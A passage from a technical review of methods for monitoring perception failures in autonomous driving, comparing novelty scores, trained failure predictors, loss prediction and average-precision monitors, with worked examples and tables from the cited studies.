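| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Artificially corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The output score does better wherever the classes are familiar, and much better on unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class. Feature distance does slightly better on two of the three sets of new classes. The error rates for new classes are high because every accepted image of a new class counts as an error. Across all their datasets, the researchers found no method that consistently beat the simple output scores.

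Part of the reason is that novelty benchmarks count a familiar image as ordinary even when the network gets it wrong. A detector therefore gains by giving that image a normal score, whereas a failure monitor should flag it. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) compared nine scores on 13 networks and concluded that newer methods had become better at ignoring errors on familiar images but little better at finding new classes.

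Yang and colleagues also built a set of 31,807 images from 637 new classes, chosen to look as much like ImageNet photographs as possible. The newer scores responded more strongly to familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, such as drawings, than to these new classes. They could also respond to harmless changes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich didn't change the network's answer, but two of the newer scores then ranked the image almost 40% lower, indicating that it was much more unusual.

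One response is to combine the two kinds of score, as Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) do in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They accept an answer only if its novelty score and its confidence score both pass their thresholds. The novelty score helped considerably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but very little when they were similar. Their main measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data. By that measure, two scores can never do worse than one, because setting a threshold to accept everything has the same effect as removing that score. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than its existence.

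All of these experiments use whole-image classification. In object detection, a missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no class probability. A score for the whole scene is still available in that case, which is one reason to keep studying novelty detectors for driving.

### A monitor that doesn't use the perception network

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* provides the strongest evidence for novelty scores in driving. It uses a *vision foundation model*, a large image network trained on broad data for general use, to extract features from a perception network's training images. It then fits a density to those features and scores new images by how improbable their features are under that density.

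Software updates to the perception network don't affect this monitor, and a supplier can use it on a network whose internals are inaccessible. It also partly avoids the cats-and-dogs problem, because a foundation model has learned to represent far more than the classes a driving network needs.

The training images came from Cityscapes, a dataset of German city streets. The best monitor combined the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, with a *normalising flow*. The flow is a network that learns a reversible mapping from the encoder's features to a standard bell-shaped distribution, which lets the monitor calculate a density. The researchers set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images, then counted how many shifted images the monitor also accepted. For the real weather in ACDC, they fitted the monitor to that dataset's clear-weather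 images instead of Cityscapes.

| Shifted images | Share accepted without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road, such as lost cargo | 16% |
| Objects inserted by an image generator | 2% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% |
| Denser synthetic fog | 0% |
| Real snow (ACDC) | 4% |
| Real rain (ACDC) | 35% |

The foundation model had an AUROC of 0.95 on the real hazards. On the same images, seven established novelty scores, all computed from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.80. On the inserted objects, the best of the seven reached 0.61, while the foundation model reached 0.99. One of the seven, which uses the network's gradients, nearly matched the foundation model on denser fog and synthetic rain, so the foundation model's advantage is clearest for new objects.

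The choice of density model made a large difference. With the same Grounding DINO features, the AUROC for inserted objects was 0.60 for a simple average of similarities to the training images, 0.76 for a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and 0.99 for the flow. The features evidently contained the difference, but the simpler measures detected it less reliably, much as irrelevant directions hid such differences in the experiments of Li, Lu and colleagues. But with features from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, the flow did worse than the mixture on real hazards (0.88 against 0.94). The researchers identified the best combination of features and density model by testing on the shifts themselves, which a developer preparing for unknown conditions couldn't do. They also used a few shifted images to set the alarm threshold, although fitting the density required none.

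The condition a monitor detects less reliably can be the one that causes more errors. The ACDC rain images mostly show wet roads after rain, which look much like dry ones, and the monitor accepted about a third of them. It flagged nearly all the snow images. Yet the Faster R-CNN that Mahin and colleagues tested on the same dataset missed more pedestrians in rain than in snow. The comparison is loose because the monitor and Faster R-CNN learned from different images, but it is a reason not to assume that a high novelty score means a high risk of error.

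### Ranking errors or removing bad conditions

The researchers tested the link between novelty and errors directly by checking whether filtering out unusual images improved *semantic segmentation*, the task of giving every pixel a class such as road or person. They trained three segmentation networks on Cityscapes and tested them on the Indian Driving Dataset, which contains urban, rural and highway scenes. They used the Grounding DINO monitor to rank the Indian images by similarity to Cityscapes and kept only the most similar 75%, 50% or 25%.

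They measured quality by mean intersection over union. For each class, this metric divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that either the network or the annotators assigned to the class. It then averages the results over the classes.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most similar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
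| Most similar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most similar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Segmentation quality rises at every step for every network. Discarding images at random would leave it about the same on average, so the novelty score contains information about segmentation quality. The monitor ranks the images identically for all three networks because it uses nothing from any of them. It seems to have found images that are difficult for any network trained on Cityscapes, but it cannot pick out errors that only one of the three makes.

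With ResNet-50, rejecting three quarters of the images raised the score by only 5.8 points. If the score were a simple average over images, which is only roughly true, the rejected images would score about 42% and the accepted ones 49%. The network therefore did not do much worse on most of the rejected images than on the accepted ones. Another measure, the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, rose by only 2.4 points.

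The experiment also leaves out what happens after an alarm. The researchers removed the rejected images, which they acknowledge is equivalent to a perfectly reliable handover to a perfectly reliable driver. A vehicle that handed over control on three frames in four would provide little automation.

Every test image is Indian, so the improvement comes from differences in score among images that are all unusual, rather than from separating Indian streets from German ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, the same monitor flags virtually the entire Indian dataset, including the quarter on which the networks did best. This supports the idea that a graded score can be more useful than a verdict of "shifted" or "not shifted".

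But the Indian images also differ from one another. The average could rise because the monitor picks out the individual images that a network segments badly, or only because it ranks rural roads as less familiar than city streets and so removes a whole group of difficult scenes.

An invented example shows that the second explanation can account for all of a monitor's apparent ability to predict failures. A car records 1,000 frames by day, of which 50 contain a failure, and 1,000 at night, of which 300 do. Its monitor scores every night frame above every day frame, but orders the frames within each group at random. Discarding the higher-scoring half removes the night frames and cuts the failure rate from 17.5% to 5%. The monitor's AUROC for failures is 0.72 over all 2,000 frames, but 0.5 within each group, which is no better than chance.

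Such a monitor could help a car that can avoid driving at night. But on a dark road, the monitor can't distinguish the frame with the missed pedestrian from the frames around it. To find out which explanation holds for the Indian images, researchers would have to group them by scene type and check whether, within each group, the networks perform worst at segmenting the images with the highest novelty scores. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* reports only averages over the images that remain after filtering.

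## How does a monitor learn to predict perception failures?

A failure predictor learns from frames a perception model got right and frames it got wrong, so its designers don't have to assume that errors come with unusual inputs. Rahman and colleagues trace the idea to monitors for human-pose estimation and other vision tasks. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a small drone flying through a forest. The drone's software estimated depth from a single camera and used the estimates to judge which of 78 possible paths would hit something. The researchers checked these judgements against depth from a stereo camera, then trained a monitor to predict from the camera images how unreliable the judgements would be. When the predicted failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways or vertically for a few seconds to get a better view. With this monitor,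 the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average without crashing.

### From labelled frames to a trained monitor

Keser and Knoll propose *Layer Feature Attention* (LFA), a method for training a monitor for an object detector that works on camera images. They take a detector trained on general photographs, train it further on driving images and then freeze its weights. Any later change to the weights could put the monitor out of date.

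Next, they run the frozen detector on labelled images that it has not trained on. KITTI has 7,481 labelled images, of which they use 60% to train the detector, 20% to train the monitor and 20% to test both. The monitor needs separate training images because a network makes unusually few errors on its own, as the ResNet-34 that Guérin and colleagues tested did. A monitor trained on the detector's images would have few errors to learn from, and the detector's activations on those images might not resemble its activations on new ones. However, this split leaves only about 1,500 KITTI images to train the monitor, and the detector can't learn from any of them.

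The third step pairs each of the detector's boxes with the true box of the same class that it overlaps most, subject to the minimum overlap of 0.5. If the two boxes are the same size, a sideways shift of one third of their width reduces the overlap to exactly 0.5. For a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide, an error of five pixels therefore counts as a miss. Keser and Knoll merge all categories into "vehicle" and "people", so a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian is not an error. Each image then gets a single label:

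$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one true object has no matching detection} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The monitor's input comes from the detector's *backbone*, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. LFA uses a ResNet-50 backbone with four stages. Each stage produces a stack of maps, and each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at every position in the image. LFA averages each map over the whole image, which reduces the four stages' outputs to lists of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. Averaging makes the monitor small and fast, but it discards where each pattern appears. The averages may change very little when the image contains one small pedestrian.

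A small network learns to predict the label from these lists. It converts them to the same length, then passes them through a transformer block, which computes how much weight to give each input. The second stage received half of the weight on KITTI with Faster R-CNN, and the third stage received about two thirds on the more varied BDD100K images. The whole monitor has 1.8 million parameters and takes less than a millisecond per image.

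Error frames are usually in the minority, and a network can then achieve a low training penalty by answering "no error" almost every time. Keser and Knoll counter this by multiplying the penalty on error frames by a weight

$$w = \frac{\text{number of frames without an error}}{\text{number of frames with an error}}$$

If 10% of the training frames contain an error, $w$ is 9. The weight also changes what the monitor's output means. For a frame whose true chance of error is $p$, the output that minimises the weighted penalty is not $p$ but

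$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + (1 - p)}$$

With $w = 9$, a frame that has a 10% chance of error gets an output of 0.5. Whatever the share of error frames in the training data, an output of 0.5 means the frame is as risky as the average training frame. If a developer reads 0.5 as "more likely wrong than right" and uses it as the threshold, the monitor will raise an alarm on every frame that is riskier than average.

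Yatbaz and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold by the relative cost of missed errors and false alarms. Suppose that an undetected failure costs $C_m$, a false alarm costs $C_f$, and an alarm always prevents the harm. An alarm is then worthwhile when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, or

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If an undetected failure is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 in 21, about 4.8%. With $w = 9$, that corresponds to an output of 0.31. A trained network's outputs only approximate these values, so the developer has to check the threshold on labelled frames that neither network has trained on.

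### What Layer Feature Attention achieved

Keser and Knoll tested LFA with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR. The table compares LFA with a simpler monitor that uses only the last stage of the backbone.

| Dataset and detector | AUROC, LFA | AUROC, last stage only | Error frames missed, LFA | Error frames missed, last stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.912 | 0.891 | 21% | 6% |
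| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 0.793 | 20% | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.805 | 0.774 | 13% | 33% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 0.697 | 3% | 4% |

LFA has the higher AUROC in every row, although with DETR on BDD100K a monitor using only the detector's confidence scores came close, at 0.798. All the AUROCs are lower on BDD100K, which has more variety in weather, light and scenery.

With DETR on KITTI, LFA ranks frames better but misses more than three times as many error frames at its threshold. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR making few errors on KITTI, which left the two classes very unbalanced. Their other figures don't fit this explanation well. The simpler monitor has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.95, which at a recall of 94% implies a precision of about 96%. If F1 refers to error frames, as it usually does, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.891 can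 reach that precision only if at least 59% of the test frames contain an error. LFA's precision works out at 98%, so its extra misses probably come from a stricter threshold, which also produced fewer false alarms.

The same calculation weakens the researchers' claim that LFA's learned weights are essential for catching errors. When they replaced these weights with a plain average of the four stages, the share of missed error frames on KITTI with Faster R-CNN rose from 20% to 28%. But the F1 score stayed at 0.70, so precision rose from about 62% to 68%. Part of the increase in misses therefore reflects a different trade-off between misses and false alarms. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell only from 0.842 to 0.820.

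The 3% in the last row is also hard to interpret because Keser and Knoll don't report the false-alarm rates or the share of frames that contain an error.

Some of LFA's apparent false alarms occurred on the KITTI images with incomplete annotations, and Keser and Knoll suggest that the monitor was responding to real gaps there. But the detector had found the unlabelled objects, so labelling them would not make these frames error frames unless the detector had also missed another unlabelled object.

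Faulty annotations still put wrong labels on some of the monitor's training examples. *Accelerating deep neural networks for efficient scene understanding in automotive cyber-physical systems* (2021) describes a manual check of 64 driving images. In half of the apparent errors, the detector had found a real object that was missing from the annotations or had a problem with its box.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

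A failure predictor can learn only the kind of failure its labels describe. Ferreira and colleagues point out that engineers can easily state a safety objective, such as not colliding with a human, but have trouble turning it into a condition that a monitor can check from camera data. The developer of a failure predictor defines that condition when choosing the labels. The choice of labels probably affects the vehicle's behaviour more than the choice between LFA and a simpler network.

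Researchers have used at least four kinds of failure label. Rahman and colleagues describe an early monitor that predicts whether the detector's mean average precision on an image is below a preset value. Keser and Knoll label a frame as an error if the detector misses any object. Yatbaz and colleagues count only misses in a corridor ahead of the car. A fourth kind of label counts only errors that make the vehicle's plan worse.

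An invented street scene with 20 vehicles and five people, including one cyclist, shows how much these labels can differ. Each row of the table describes a different error the detector might make in this scene, with everything else correct. The first label applies if mean average precision is below 0.75. The corridor is 50 metres long and extends 5.5 metres to each side.

| What the detector gets wrong | Low average precision | Any missed object | Miss in the corridor | Worse plan |
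|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a parked car in a side street | no | yes | no | no |
| Misses 12 parked cars, all 8 m to the left | yes | yes | no | no |
| Misses a cyclist 40 m ahead who is moving as fast as the car | no | yes | yes | no |
| Misses a pedestrian stepping out 15 m ahead | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Misses a child 7 m to the right who is running towards the road | no | yes | no | yes |
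| Reports a car ahead that isn't there | no | no | no | yes |

Low average precision is the least useful of the four labels here. When a detector makes no false detections, its average precision for a class equals the share of that class it finds. Missing 12 of the 20 vehicles gives 0.40 for vehicles and 1 for people, a mean of 0.70. Missing the pedestrian gives 1 for vehicles and 0.80 for people, a mean of 0.90. The label thus marks the harmless frame as a failure and the dangerous one as a success. Keser and Knoll rejected this kind of label because averaging can hide individual misses.

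Counting any missed object solves that problem but makes crowded frames much more likely to count as errors. If a detector has an independent 3% chance of missing each object, a frame with two objects contains a miss 6% of the time and a frame with 20 objects 46% of the time. A monitor could then get a good AUROC by learning to recognise busy streets, without learning which objects the detector is likely to miss. Yatbaz and colleagues found that, even within their corridor, frames in which the detector was more confident were more likely to contain a miss, probably because they contained more objects.

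The corridor removes most of the harmless misses, and a developer needs only the positions of the true objects to apply it. But because its shape is fixed, it includes the cyclist, who needs no reaction, and leaves out the child, who does need one. Widening it would include the child but also many people just walking on the pavement.

### Errors that change the plan

To label frames by their effect on the plan, a developer needs a planner and a way to score its decisions. Let $z$ be the detector's output, $s$ the true scene, $\pi$ the planner and $\mathcal{L}$ a cost that is higher for worse plans. The developer can run the planner once on the detected objects and once on the true ones, and label the frame an error if

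$$\mathcal{L}(\pi(z), s) - \mathcal{L}(\pi(s), s) > \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference that matters. This is possible only with recorded data, where the true scene is available, but a monitor could then learn to predict the label from activations in the usual way.

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) measured a similar difference for a different purpose, which was to determine when a vehicle should use extra computation on perception. They compared the decisions that followed from the same detector at low and high image resolution. Their braking controller looks for objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide and chooses between keeping speed, decelerating and braking hard. On 3,376 frames from nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, switching to the higher resolution changed the loss from the decision in only 273 frames (8%).

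Better detection did not always lead to a better decision. Among nuScenes frames where both detection quality and decision cost changed, the two moved in opposite directions in 25% to 51%, depending on the measure of detection quality. In one frame, the higher resolution let the detector find a bus it had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software estimated its position from a single camera and placed it in the path, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily. Under a label based on missed objects, the higher-resolution output would still count as better.

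The clearest evidence that a plan-based label reduces unnecessary alarms comes not from perception but from the part of the driving software that forecasts how other road users will move, which Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) monitored in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*. Suppose the software forecasts that a nearby car will stay in its lane. The forecast is equally wrong whether the car turns into the automated vehicle's lane or away from it, but only the first error is dangerous and requires a response.

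Their monitor samples possible futures from the forecast instead of learning from labelled failures. It calculates the planner's cost for each future, with higher costs for less safe situations. When the forecast moment arrives, the monitor calculates the actual cost and raises an alarm if it is high compared with the sampled ones. A false alarm is one raised when the actual cost is not in the top 5% of the forecast cost distribution. If the monitor takes 59 samples and raises an alarm only when the actual cost is at least as high as all of them, the chance of a false alarm is at most $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.9%. The same setting gives no useful guarantee about missed alarms, because the bounds on false and missed alarms always add up to 1.

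To test the plan-based monitor, the researchers labelled 2,568 stretches of driving by hand and found harmful forecast errors in 3.5% of them. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a simpler monitor that raised an alarm whenever a road user did something that was unlikely under the forecast. At their best thresholds, the plan-based monitor missed 8% of the harmful errors with a false-alarm rate of 8%, while the simpler one missed 25% with a false-alarm rate of 46%. On collision-free recordings of human driving, the plan-based monitor raised alarms in 5% to 6% of cases and the simpler one in 59%.

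Even so, most of the plan-based monitor's alarms in the first test were false. Its 8% settings imply roughly 80 correct alarms and 210 false ones, because harmful errors were so rare. The method also can't detect a missed pedestrian, because it calculates the actual cost from the vehicle's own perception, and that cost stays low if the detector never reports the pedestrian.

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the idea to perception. They argue that perception failures are too frequent for a vehicle to carry out a safety manoeuvre after each one. Suppose that the radar finds a car ahead, the camera does not, and the perception software trusts the camera. Their method constructs an alternative scene that includes the car and forecasts how both scenes will develop. It then calculates

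$$\Pr(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

where $A$ is the risk to the current plan in the scene as perceived, $B$ is the risk in the alternative scene and $\theta$ is the highest acceptable risk. A high value means that the plan looks safe now but would probably be dangerous if the radar is right. On 100 simulated perception failures, the method had about twice the F1 score of the best competing approach.

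This works only if some component has detected the car, since the method needs that detection to construct the alternative scene. A predictor such as LFA could in principle raise an alarm when every sensor's output omits the car. But it gives one score for the whole image, which would not show the planner where the missing object is or whether it matters.

Plan-based labels also have drawbacks for training, because they make positive examples rarer and tie the monitor to a particular planner as well as a particular detector. Pham Cong and Luong found that the same change in perception could help one planner and harm another. A developer who updates the planner may therefore have to relabel the data and retrain the monitor, even if perception has not changed.

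### Predicting the loss

A monitor can learn to predict the perception model's *loss*, the number that measures how far an output is from the truth during training, instead of a yes-or-no label. Yoo and Kweon (2019) introduced a small add-on network for this in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*. They used it to choose which unlabelled images people should annotate next, on the assumption that a model learns most from images with a high loss. Much like LFA, the add-on averages the activations from several layers and combines them into one number.

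Yoo and Kweon first trained the add-on to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual loss, but this worked poorly. They were training the main model at the same time, so its losses kept falling, and the add-on mostly learned to follow that decline. They therefore compared images in pairs. If image $i$ has a higher actual loss than image $j$, and the add-on predicts $\hat{l}_i$ and $\hat{l}_j$, its penalty is

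$$\max\left(0,\; \xi - (\hat{l}_i - \hat{l}_j)\right)$$

where $\xi$ is a margin, which they set to 1. If the predictions are 0.3 for $i$ and 0.9 for $j$, the order is wrong and the penalty is 1.6. The penalty reaches zero when $\hat{l}_i$ exceeds $\hat{l}_j$ by at least 1. The add-on thus learns to rank images by loss, which is enough for choosing what to annotate. A vehicle monitor would also need labelled data to find out which score should trigger an alarm.

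In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) examined whether a small add-on could predict errors that a much larger model failed to avoid. They studied models that answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. The probability implies an estimate of the model's own loss. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 that an image shows a pedestrian, and that probability is accurate, its expected squared loss is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

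Now suppose that at night only 60% of the images with a score of 0.9 show a pedestrian. The average loss on those images is $0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.33$. An add-on that can recognise darkness could learn to predict this loss, whereas the model's own estimate is 0.09. But the developer could use the same information to correct the model, by lowering its probability for these images to 0.6, which would reduce the average loss to 0.24.

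Gollakota and colleagues prove that a loss predictor can estimate a classifier's loss substantially better than the classifier itself can only if the classifier's probabilities are systematically wrong for some identifiable group of inputs. Which groups the predictor can identify depends on whether it receives only the classifier's output, the input as well, or also the classifier's internal activations. A successful loss predictor is therefore evidence that the classifier can be improved, unless the predictor has information that the classifier lacks, such as features from another network.

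The proof doesn't transfer directly to missed objects, which have no probability to compare with. Experiments also suggest that a separate monitor can help. In the forest experiments, Daftry and colleagues' monitor used only the camera images, yet it identified bad depth estimates better than the depth software's own uncertainty measure did.

### Predicting collisions from a planner's loss

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies loss prediction to end-to-end planners, which are single trained systems that turn sensor data into a driving path. One of the many parts of such a planner's training loss is the collision loss, which penalises paths that come too close to other road users.

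The monitor predicts only whether the collision loss is above zero, which happens when another road user comes within one metre of the car along the planned path. It doesn't predict the size of the loss because the loss measures how much the vehicles' outlines overlap but ignores their speed, so a higher value doesn't mean a worse crash. The task therefore uses yes-or-no labels again. These labels depend on the plan rather than on perception, so a frame can count as a failure even if the planner detected every object correctly.

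Between 7% and 8% of the test frames were positive. To handle the same imbalance in training, the researchers divided the negative frames into groups, trained a separate monitor on each group plus all the positive frames, and averaged the results. Unlike Keser and Knoll, they trained the monitors on the scenes the planners had learned from, though they tested them on new ones.

Their better monitor combines the planner's internal features with its forecasts of where other road users will be relative to the planned path. It had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 on all four planners they tested. When the researchers set it to catch half of the positive frames, 47% to 63% of its alarms were correct. When they set it to catch 70% of them, 37% to 43% were correct.

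Xiong and colleagues also grouped consecutive frames into events, which better reflects what a passenger would experience. With one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor caught 34% to 54% of the predicted collisions. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. They note that their 50 minutes of test driving is far too short to measure the false alarm rates a real vehicle would need, such as one per hour.

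In a simulator, the researchers connected the monitor to the brakes so that the first alarm stopped the car. With UniAD, one of the four planners, collisions fell from 63.9% of runs to 23.7%. A simple rule that checked whether the planner's own forecasts overlapped its path reduced collisions to 33.3%. The experiment shows that the alarms can come early enough to prevent some collisions. Because every simulated situation was dangerous by design, it doesn't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

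Collisions with undetected objects are the closest to a perception failure, and made up 11% to 21% of all collisions, depending on the planner. A version of the monitor using only the planner's internal features ranked frames from these collisions above ordinary frames with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89. The features may contain traces of an object that never reaches the output, or the monitor may have learned which kinds of scene tend to produce collisions.

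At a false-alarm rate of 10%, this version caught a smaller share of collisions with undetected objects than of other collisions. The gap was largest with UniAD, which passes only the objects it is tracking to its later stages. The features the monitor receives from UniAD may therefore lack much of the evidence of an undetected object. A monitor for missed objects may need activations from an earlier stage, before the perception model has decided which objects to keep, as LFA uses.

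## Can a monitor track how well perception is performing over time?

A failure predictor evaluates a single frame or plan, while an introspective performance monitor estimates a quality measure, usually one averaged over many objects or frames. Averaging helps the monitor detect a general decline, such as the effect of a dirty lens, but makes a single missed pedestrian hard to detect.

### Estimating average precision

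In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) built a monitor that predicts whether a frame's mean average precision (mAP) is below a threshold, rather than the mAP value itself. They set the threshold so that a chosen percentage of labelled frames fell below it.

For each feature map in the last layer of the detector's backbone, the monitor computes the mean, maximum and standard deviation over the image. The maximum preserves a strong response from one small part of the image, which the mean would dilute. A small network then turns these statistics into a probability. Like other failure predictors, it is trained on labelled frames. When the test frames came from the same dataset as the training frames, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 and caught 52% to 66% of the frames with low average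 precision.

The researchers suspected that crowded frames were harder, so they also tried the number of confident detections as a warning sign. On KITTI this had an AUROC of only 0.11 to 0.13, so low average precision went with few detections. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89, about as good as the trained monitor. Part of the reason may be how average precision is calculated. Missing one car reduces average precision for cars to 0.5 in a frame with two cars, but only to 0.95 in a frame with 20. On BDD100K the reversed count would have reached only about 0.63, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for the trained monitor, so there the monitor had learned something more useful than the number of objects.

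Single-frame estimates also fluctuate, because tiny changes in viewpoint can sharply change average precision between consecutive frames. A monitor that follows every change raises unnecessary alarms. A second paper by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), therefore estimates mean average precision over a sliding window of ten frames. The monitor assigns each window to one of five bands, each 0.2 wide, and raises an alarm in the lowest two, where mean average precision is below 0.4.

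Unlike LFA, the window monitor averages across the feature maps at each position, so it keeps a rough picture of where the network responds. It stacks these pictures for the ten frames and combines them across the backbone's layers.

The researchers trained the detector on one driving dataset, trained the monitor on a second and tested both on a third. The monitor put 18% to 35% of windows in the wrong band. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 88% to 95% of the windows below 0.4. Its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for two simpler monitors.

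The reported figures are slightly inconsistent. In one test, the monitor caught 95% of the poor windows at a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.889, but the reported AUROC is 0.873. Consecutive windows also share most of their frames, so the test contains far fewer independent cases than windows. The researchers removed all objects less than 25 pixels wide or high, which excludes many distant pedestrians from the measure.

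### Estimating lane quality

*LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) estimates the quality of lane detection over longer periods. It divides the OpenLane driving dataset into continuous segments of about 200 frames, or 20 seconds at ten frames a second, and its monitor estimates the lane detector's F1 score for each segment. A detected lane counts as correct if its overlap with the true lane is at least 0.5.

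LanePerf combines a description of the general scene, including the road and weather, from CLIP's image encoder with features from the lane detector for each lane it found. LanePerf processes each lane separately and averages the results, so it can handle any number of lanes. If the detector finds none, a learned placeholder takes their place. An empty output can be correct. In one sequence, the car was turning and there were no lanes to find, but a monitor based on average confidence had nothing to average and gave a score of zero. LanePerf's estimate was closer to the true score.

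The researchers trained the lane detector and the monitor in one condition and tested them in others. The table compares LanePerf's average error with that of the best of five simpler methods, which uses the detector's average confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | True F1, familiar condition | True F1, new condition | Average error, LanePerf | Average error, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
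| Residential areas | Highways | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.103 | 0.074 |
| Residential areas | Urban roads | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.135 |
| Residential areas | Parking lots | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| Clear weather | Rain | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.117 | 0.135 |
| Clear weather | Fog | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| Daytime | Night | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| Daytime | Dawn or dusk | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.118 | 0.145 |

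Over all ten new conditions, LanePerf had an average error of 0.117, compared with 0.130 for confidence. LanePerf also ranked segments fairly well. The correlation between its ranking and the true one averaged 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement, but fell to 0.51 in parking lots, where the lane detector did worst and the monitor was least accurate.

An error of about 0.12 is large compared with most changes the monitor would need to detect. The true score changed by more than LanePerf's average error only for urban roads, parking lots and rain. Averaging over many segments would cancel some of the error, but not a tendency to score a whole condition too high or too low.

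Fog and night barely changed the true score, so a novelty alarm in either condition would have been largely unnecessary. The version of LanePerf that used only image features did worst of those Wu and colleagues compared. Image features were evidently a poor substitute for information about what the lane detector did with the image.

### How an average hides a missed pedestrian

A monitor can miss a dangerous failure even if it estimates average quality perfectly. The window monitor covers two classes, vehicles and pedestrians, and mean average precision gives them equal weight. If the detector finds every vehicle, misses every pedestrian and makes no false detections, its mean average precision is 0.5. This is above the alarm threshold of 0.4, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

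A single missed person has much less effect. In the earlier street scene with 20 vehicles and five people, missing one person lowered mean average precision to 0.90. If the detector misses that person in only ten frames of a 200-frame segment with the same traffic, it misses ten of 1,000 appearances of people, and the mean falls only to 0.995. This drop of 0.005 is less than a twentieth of LanePerf's average error on its own measure.

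A developer could report the two classes separately, or count only objects near the car's path. Either change would make the measure more relevant to safety, but one miss among hundreds of correct detections would still barely change it.

A *frame-level alarm* warns that the current output is probably wrong. A *population-level alarm* warns that errors have become too common across a set of frames, such as those from one drive, one route or a whole fleet. The set can contain a dangerous miss without triggering the population-level alarm, and the alarm can sound while the output currently reaching the planner is correct.

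### Harmful and harmless shift

A monitor can also measure distribution shift for a population of inputs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of doing this for images. The most successful method runs a classifier on a batch of new images and a batch of familiar ones, then tests statistically whether the two sets of class probabilities could have come from the same distribution.

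The method needs more images to detect smaller shifts. To detect the shift in slightly more than half of the trials, it needed 20 images for large shifts, 500 for medium ones and 10,000 for small ones. The researchers note that it cannot determine whether an individual image is unusual.

They also distinguish *malignant* shifts, which damage a model's predictions, from *benign* ones, which hardly affect them. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and ran it on photographs taken from the other. The shift test detected the change in viewpoint, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

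To tell the two kinds of shift apart, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to separate new images from familiar ones. They then compared the original model's answers with the true labels on the images that the classifier most confidently identified as new. This method still needs some labels, but far fewer than checking every image would.

Detectors that work without labels often raise alarms about harmless shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) measured this for TabPFN and TabICL, two pretrained models that classify rows of a table. Seven of the paper's 14 datasets are ordinary tables, such as census and bank records, and the other seven consist of features extracted from images or text. None contains driving data. The paper called a shift benign if it reduced accuracy by no more than 4.8 percentage points, and set each detector to raise an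 alarm on 5% of batches when there was no shift.

The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm on the seven benign shifts. Mahalanobis distance is the feature-based novelty score described earlier, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common test of whether two distributions differ. CALD is the researchers' own method.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Mahalanobis distance | MMD | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
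|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
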